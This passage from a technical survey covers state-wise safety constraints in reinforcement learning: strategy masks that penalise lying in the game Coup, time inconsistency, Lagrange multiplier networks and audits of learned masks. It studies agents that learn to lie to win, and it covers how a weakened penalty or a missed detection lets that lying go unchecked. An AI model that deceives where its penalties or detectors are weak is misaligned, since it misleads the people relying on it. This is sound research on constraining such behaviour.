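For some harms, limiting the average over time is also not enough. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car, which has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average. They add that a suitable limit is hard to choose and differs between tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to averages and give each state its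 own multiplier.

Researchers could make these risks more visible by reporting the share of episodes that break the limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports this share, and its method kept it below 0.5% on two of four robot tasks while earning close to the best returns.

### Choosing a limit, a weight or a hard mask

| | Constrained learning | Strategy mask | Hard action mask |
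|---|---|---|---|
| What the user specifies | A cost and a limit on its average | Reward components and a weight for each | Which actions are forbidden in each state |
| During training | The agent may exceed the limit | No limit on the behaviour | The agent never takes a removed action |
| After training | The expected cost is near the limit if training succeeded and the environment stays the same | No limit on the behaviour | The agent never takes a removed action while the mask is on |
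| Changing one's mind | Usually requires retraining | A new weight takes effect at once | A new rule takes effect at once, but the agent may plan badly around it |

A limit is easier to discuss than a weight because people can understand "one lie in every hundred games" without knowing how the designer scaled the rewards. However, a limit is poorly suited to behaviour that must never happen.

A user of a strategy mask can get some of the benefit of a limit by measuring how the agent behaves at different weights. Keane and colleagues played 5,000 games at each of several weights on lying. A user could do the same and pick the weakest penalty that keeps the amount of lying below a chosen limit. This would take many games but no retraining.

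Starting with a weak penalty can also protect performance. In the earlier Left/Right example, the agent trained only to win went left under a weight of −3, which avoided the lie but scored only 3. Under a weight of −1.5, Right totals 3.5 and Left totals 3, so the agent goes right. Honesty then totals 4 and lying totals 3.5, so the agent plays honestly and scores 4, the best score possible without lying.

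The test games also give an upper limit on the remaining risk. If 5,000 independent games contain no lies, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of similar games would contain one. This limit applies only while the agent faces the same kinds of opponents.

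## Letting the component weights vary from state to state

A limit on average behaviour still gives the agent the same weight in every state, and one weight rarely suits all of them. In the earlier example with states A and B, the break-even weight on lying was −1 in A and −5 in B. A user could apply −6 everywhere, but a heavy weight magnifies errors in the Lie estimates and can make the agent avoid mostly honest plans that carry a small risk of a later lie. An algorithm can instead learn a state-specific strategy mask from experience. This mask is a function *m*(*s*) that returns a separate list of weights for each state.

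When Keane and colleagues introduced strategy masks in January 2025, they knew of methods that learn an action mask for each state, but of none that learn state-by-state weights for a behaviour's reward components. No later paper appears to have done this for lying or anything similar. In the closest work, *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with three objectives, energy, safety and achievement, and gave it their weights as an input. They then froze the agent and trained a second network to choose the weights in each state, rewarding that network only for long-term survival. In small grid worlds, the second network learned to shift priority between the objectives as circumstances changed, and the agent did better on the survival task than with any of the fixed weights they tested.

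This is a working *m*(*s*), but it would not keep an agent from lying. If the second network were rewarded only for winning at Coup, it would learn to remove the weight on lying wherever a lie helps the agent win. A learned mask can restrain a behaviour only if something besides the main reward determines the weights.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *SAW* (2026) both adjust the weights on several rewards while a language model trains. These weights depend on the progress of training, not on the state.

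### Why the convergence theorem no longer applies

Keane and colleagues don't work out what happens when the mask varies, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines. Suppose the agent uses *m*(*s*) only to choose actions, and its component values are exact for the policy π that results. Multiplying those values by the current state's weights gives

$$\vec m(s)\cdot\vec Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[\vec m(s)\cdot\vec r+\gamma\,\vec m(s)\cdot\vec Q(s',\pi(s'))\big],\qquad \pi(s')=\arg\max_{a'}\;\vec m(s')\cdot\vec Q(s',a').$$

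The first equation values the future by *m*(*s*), but the agent's next choice maximises the total under *m*(*s′*). With a fixed mask the two are the same, so the last term is a maximum and the formula is the ordinary equation for optimal Q-values. Writing *q*(*s*, *a*) for *m*(*s*)·*Q*(*s*, *a*) shows what a varying mask adds:

$$q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\vec m(s)\cdot\vec r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')+\gamma\,\big(\vec m(s)-\vec m(s')\big)\cdot\vec Q(s',\pi(s'))\Big].$$

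The extra term disappears only if the weights stay the same from one state to the next or the changes cancel out. The convergence proof also fails when the mask varies. Keane and colleagues use one mask at both *s* and *s′*, so they can treat the next state's value as a maximum. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between the estimates they are taken over. With a varying mask, a tiny change in the estimates can switch the next action and make its value under *m*(*s*) jump.

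In the Left/Right example, Left is worth (3, 0), and Right leads to a second choice between a lie worth (5, 1) and an honest move worth (4, 0). If the weights are (1, −3) at the start and (1, −0.5) at the second choice, the agent lies at the second choice, because lying totals 4.5 and honesty totals 4. Right therefore has the values (5, 1), which total only 2 under the starting weights, so the agent goes left for 3. Going right and playing honestly would have totaled 4 under either set of weights. The agent also went left in the earlier version of this example, but there its stored values were out of date and retraining could fix them. More training would not change its choice here, because the values are already correct.

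Economists and control theorists call this problem time inconsistency. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) studies it for preferences that change with the state and distinguishes three kinds of agent. A precommitted agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. A naive agent plans as if it will never change its mind, but later changes it. A sophisticated agent takes its later choices into account when it plans.

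| Agent | At the start | At the second choice | Values (Win, Lie) | Total under starting weights | Total under later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Right | Honest | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Naive | Right | Lie | (5, 1) | 2 | 4.5 |
| Sophisticated | Left | None | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

An agent that follows the equations above is the sophisticated kind. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo show that such an agent needs a family of values, one for each possible set of preferences, rather than a single value function. For weighted sums, the agent can get this family with little computation by applying any state's weights to the same vector of component values.

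In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, Lesmana and Pun (2021) developed algorithms that find sophisticated policies by working backwards, and tested them on a problem of choosing investments. Working backwards suits a game with a last decision, but if the agent can return to earlier states, there may be no stable policy.

For example, suppose an agent can stop in state X and receive component values of (2, 0), stop in state Y and receive (4, 5), or move from either state to the other and receive an immediate reward of (0, 1). The weights are (1, 0) in X and (0, 1) in Y, and γ is 0.9.

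| Current policy | Comparison under that state's weights | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in both | In X, moving is worth 3.6 and stopping 2 | Move in X |
| Move in X, stop in Y | In Y, moving is worth 5.95 and stopping 5 | Move in Y |
| Move in both | In X, moving is worth 0 and stopping 2 | Stop in X |
| Stop in X, move in Y | In Y, moving is worth 1 and stopping 5 | Stop in Y |

The last change leads back to the first row, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest total never settles on a policy. A fixed mask can't produce such a cycle, because every change of policy improves the same total.

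### Training on a state-weighted reward

The designer can avoid this by putting the weights into the reward. The product *m*(*s*)·*r* is a single number that depends only on the state, the action and the next state, so ordinary Q-learning applies and converges as usual.

However, the weights now mean something different, because each reward is multiplied by the weight in the state where the agent earns it. In the Left/Right example, the agent goes right and then lies, for a total of 4.5. The weight of −3 at the start has no effect because the agent cannot lie there. Likewise, in Coup the weight on Win would matter only at the decision that ends the game.

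The weighting is also fixed during training. A designer could keep some flexibility by storing a separate value for each weighted component. A user could then double the penalty on lying in every state, but couldn't make it heavier in one state relative to another. In states where the training weight was 0, multiplying the component later wouldn't restore the penalty.

An algorithm can learn such weights with a second, outer loop of training. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives a shaping reward *f* a learned weight *z*(*s*, *a*). The inner loop trains the policy on *r* + *zf*, and the outer loop adjusts *z* so that the resulting policy earns more of the true reward *r*. The aim is to use a designer's helpful shaping rewards and ignore the unhelpful ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes the drawback that the outer loop must estimate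 how a change in the weights will alter what the agent learns.

If the shaping reward were a penalty for lying and the true reward were winning, the outer loop would lower the penalty's weight wherever lying wins games. The survival-trained network has the same flaw. To prevent it, the outer loop needs a separate limit on lying.

### A Lagrange multiplier for each state

Constrained reinforcement learning supplies such a limit, and its Lagrange multiplier can vary with the state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) replaces the usual limit on average cost with a state-wise constraint, which requires the expected future cost to be within the limit *d* from every possible starting state. If two starting states are equally likely and have expected costs of 0 and 1, the average meets a limit of 0.5, but the second state violates the state-wise constraint.

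In some states, the agent can't meet any safety limit, whatever it does. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres away, braking can't prevent a collision. Ma and colleagues call such states infeasible and require safety only in the others.

A multiplier network with parameters ξ returns λ(*s*). The algorithm trains the policy to maximise

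$$\mathbb E_s\big[Q_R(s,a)-\lambda(s)\,\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\big],$$

where $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the Q-values for reward and cost, and it updates the network by

$$\xi\leftarrow\xi+\eta\;\mathbb E_s\big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\,\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(s)\big].$$

The multiplier rises in states where the expected cost is above the limit and falls in states where it is below. In each state the policy effectively uses the strategy mask (1, −λ(*s*)). If states A and B each had their own multiplier and a limit of 0.5 expected lies, the multipliers would stay around 1 and 5, the two break-even weights, without anyone calculating those weights.

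The multipliers also indicate how the limit affects the agent in each state. In theory, λ(*s*) is 0 where the limit doesn't affect the agent's choice, is positive where the agent is right at the limit, and grows without bound where no policy can meet it. In their navigation tests, Ma and colleagues treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite. In one episode, the multiplier rose above 2 when moving blocks got in a robot's way, and the robot turned and waited. The multiplier fell when the blocks moved off and reached 0 near the destination.

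In these tests, a robot had to collect bonuses while taking dangerous actions no more than 10% of the time. The last column under each task shows how many of the 100 episodes broke this limit.

| Method | Button task: return | Button task: over the limit | Goal task: return | Goal task: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier network | 17.1 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 73 | 18.6 | 77 |
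| TRPO, single multiplier | 18.8 | 52 | 12.5 | 69 |
| PPO, single multiplier | 20.5 | 66 | 11.0 | 47 |

The reduction in dangerous episodes is large, but the comparison favours the network. An agent that only just meets an average limit will exceed it in about half its episodes. A designer could reduce that share by tightening the average limit, which Ma and colleagues didn't try. Their method also builds on soft actor-critic, while the other three methods use different base algorithms, so the multiplier network is not the only difference.

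The paper claims too much about returns. One theorem is that the best state-wise policy earns at least as much as the best policy under an average limit. Another is that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-wise limit also meets the average one. The average limit therefore leaves more policies to choose from, so its best return can't be lower. Both theorems can hold only if the two best returns are equal. In the navigation tests, the network's returns were the lowest of the four.

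### Limiting the worst moment

Summing costs over time can still hide a single dangerous moment. Reachability-constrained learning, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead limits the worst violation that lies ahead. If *h*(*s*) is positive when a state is unsafe, the worst future violation satisfies

$$V_h(s)=\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\},$$

and the constraint is that it must not exceed 0. For a drone that has to stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, *h* is −0.1 at a height of 1.4 and +0.1 at 1.6. One moment at 1.6 breaks the constraint, however well the drone flies afterwards.

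The learning rule again weights each state by λ(*s*), which is capped so that the multipliers of infeasible states don't grow without bound. Yu and colleagues prove that the rule converges to a locally optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, some policy meets the constraint, and the multipliers change more slowly than the policy. In the drone test, the agent learned to follow a circular path closely without leaving the permitted band. Agents with a single multiplier or a fixed penalty earned more reward, but only by leaving the band. The method reduces violations more after training than during it, because the agent explores the edge of the safe region early in training.

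This constraint also avoids time inconsistency. If the worst violation from now on is at most 0, the same is true from every later state on the path, so a plan that is permitted now stays permitted. The multipliers differ between states but all serve one consistent goal, which a freely chosen *m*(*s*) lacks.

### Why a multiplier network oscillates

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that their method still oscillated. A single multiplier already tends to overshoot because it lags behind the policy. Zhang and colleagues, who worked on the problem in 2026, explain that a neural network makes it worse because it generalises. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. Once the policy learns to avoid the hazard, training includes fewer examples of it, and the network can stop producing a penalty that the agent still needs.

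In an extreme case of the first problem, the network can't distinguish a hazard from the safe spot beside it, so it gives both the same multiplier. If the hazard is 1 above the limit and the safe spot is 0.2 below it, the average excess is 0.4. The update therefore raises the multiplier in both places, although it should fall in the safe one.

Zhang and colleagues made two changes. The first is a quadratic penalty, which turns the Lagrangian into an augmented Lagrangian. If *F*(*s*) is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, a violation now costs the agent

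$$\lambda(s)\,F(s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,F(s)^2,$$

where ρ sets the strength of the extra term. The weight on a small further increase in cost is therefore λ(*s*) + ρ*F*(*s*), or 0 if that sum is negative. With λ at 1 and ρ at 2, the weight is 2 when the excess is 0.5 and falls to 1 when the agent gets back to the limit. The agent feels the penalty immediately, without waiting for the multiplier to catch up, much as with the proportional term in a PID controller. The algorithm multiplies ρ by 1.01 whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

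The second change concerns how the network learns. For each sampled state, the algorithm computes a dual target, the value that the multiplier should move to:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F(s),\,0\}.$$

This is the same as the weight just used for the policy. The network then learns to match the targets by ordinary regression, reducing the squared error in five small steps after every 200 policy updates.

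Where the target is above 0, the first of those steps points in the same direction as the usual gradient update, so any benefit there must come from the later steps. If the targets stay fixed, these steps can correct unwanted changes that an update for one state caused in another. Training oscillated more when Zhang and colleagues replaced regression with the usual update and kept the quadratic penalty, so the regression seems to matter.

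They also prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the sequence of policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that the return is concave in the policy, and that the cost is convex. Convexity fails even in simple driving problems. For example, steering left or right around an obstacle may be safe, but the average of the two actions causes a collision.

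### How well the stabilised network works

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, including keeping to a speed limit, reaching a goal, circling inside a boundary and pressing buttons among hazards. Each agent trained for four million steps, with five training runs per task. They compared the method with seven others. Four of these used the same underlying algorithm, one each with a single multiplier, a PID multiplier, an earlier augmented Lagrangian and the original multiplier network.

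The new method had the best overall combination of return and safety, and its training curves were much steadier than those of the original network. The PID multiplier and the earlier augmented Lagrangian also reduced the oscillations, but they often lowered the return. Zhang and colleagues summarise the results by rescaling each task so that its worst and best results are 1 apart, then averaging across tasks. This shows which method ranked highest but not by how much, because the rescaled gap is 1 whether the original gap was trivial or huge.

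The learned multipliers also look sensible. In the goal task, the stabilised network gave obstacles high multipliers and open space low ones. At higher speeds, the multipliers rose around the obstacles, because the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside them, because the robot would leave sooner. The original network gave nearly every position a high multiplier at high speed.

Zhang and colleagues set the limit on expected discounted cost at 0.1 rather than zero, to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. A limit of zero would also mean that a multiplier could rise but never fall, because the costs are never negative and so the excess *F* couldn't be negative either.

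The tolerance brings back some time inconsistency. With γ at 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur in 230 steps has a discounted cost just under the limit of 0.1. One step later the cost is just over 0.1, and the same plan breaks the limit. The effect is small here, but it would grow with a looser limit.

### Multipliers outside the standard tests

The three multiplier-network papers described so far come from overlapping teams at Tsinghua University, so examples from elsewhere are valuable. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) used a state-dependent multiplier in a planner for highway driving. Their cost function depends on the distance to other vehicles and how fast the gap is closing. The learned policy generates a path, and a conventional planner refines it. In simulation, the combination was safer and performed better than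 either part alone.

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead used λ(*s*) to decide how closely a robot should imitate a person. An operator can take over the robot during training, but people are less reliable at some steps than at others. When hanging up a decorative knot, for example, operators pick it up in much the same way each time but vary a lot when they guide it onto a small hook.

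The robot's policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where β(*s*) is the average action that people take in that state. With λ at 0 the robot relies entirely on its own Q-values, and with λ at 9 imitation gets nine-tenths of the weight. The multiplier rises when the robot strays further from the human action than a tolerance, which is wider where people are inconsistent. To keep training stable, the multiplier network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others.

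Zhao and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with real robot arms. On the knot task, the robot reached a 100% success rate after 60 minutes of training, while a robot that only imitated people dropped to 40%. In final tests of 15 trials, two other reinforcement-learning methods never completed that task. When the experimenters moved a bin as the robot was closing its lid, the new method succeeded in 93% of trials and pure imitation in 7%.

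These results don't isolate the benefit of varying the weight by state. In one task, a constant weight of 0.5 worked as well as the learned multiplier at first, but its performance fell later as the operator's mistakes accumulated. However, the learned multiplier also differed from the constant in size and timing, because it often averaged more than 1 early on and changed during training. A single weight that changes over time would have been a better comparison.

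### Labels and audits for a learned mask

A strategy mask for lying could use the same method. The designer would set a limit on expected future lies from each state, train a multiplier network on the Lie component and use (1, −λ(*s*)) as the mask. This mask would depend much more on the labels than a fixed one does. Both use the labels to estimate how much lying each action leads to, but the learned mask also uses those estimates to set the weight, so it needs a reliable cost signal in every kind of state the agent will meet.

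If a detector missed most lies in one kind of state, the estimated cost there would be too low and the multiplier would fall. This would weaken the penalty even for the lies the detector caught in those states. With a fixed mask, the missed lies would still go unpunished, but the weight on the others would stay the same.

A low weight is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the agent has no reason to lie in that state, that the detector missed the lies, that the agent never visited the state in training, or that the network lost a penalty it had learned earlier. A user can read all four weights of a fixed mask in Coup at a glance, but a learned mask is a neural network, so someone has to check its output state by state.

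An audit should therefore concentrate on the states with low weights. The designer could record the weights while the agent plays and draw a random sample of the low-weight states. A person or a more accurate detector could then check what the agent did in each one. If a sample of 300 contains no lies, the designer can be 95% confident that the agent lies in fewer than 1% of all low-weight states.

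A minimum penalty would reduce the harm from whatever the audit misses. With weights of (1, −*c* − λ(*s*)), the network could strengthen the penalty in some states but never weaken it below *c*, and the user could still change *c* after training.
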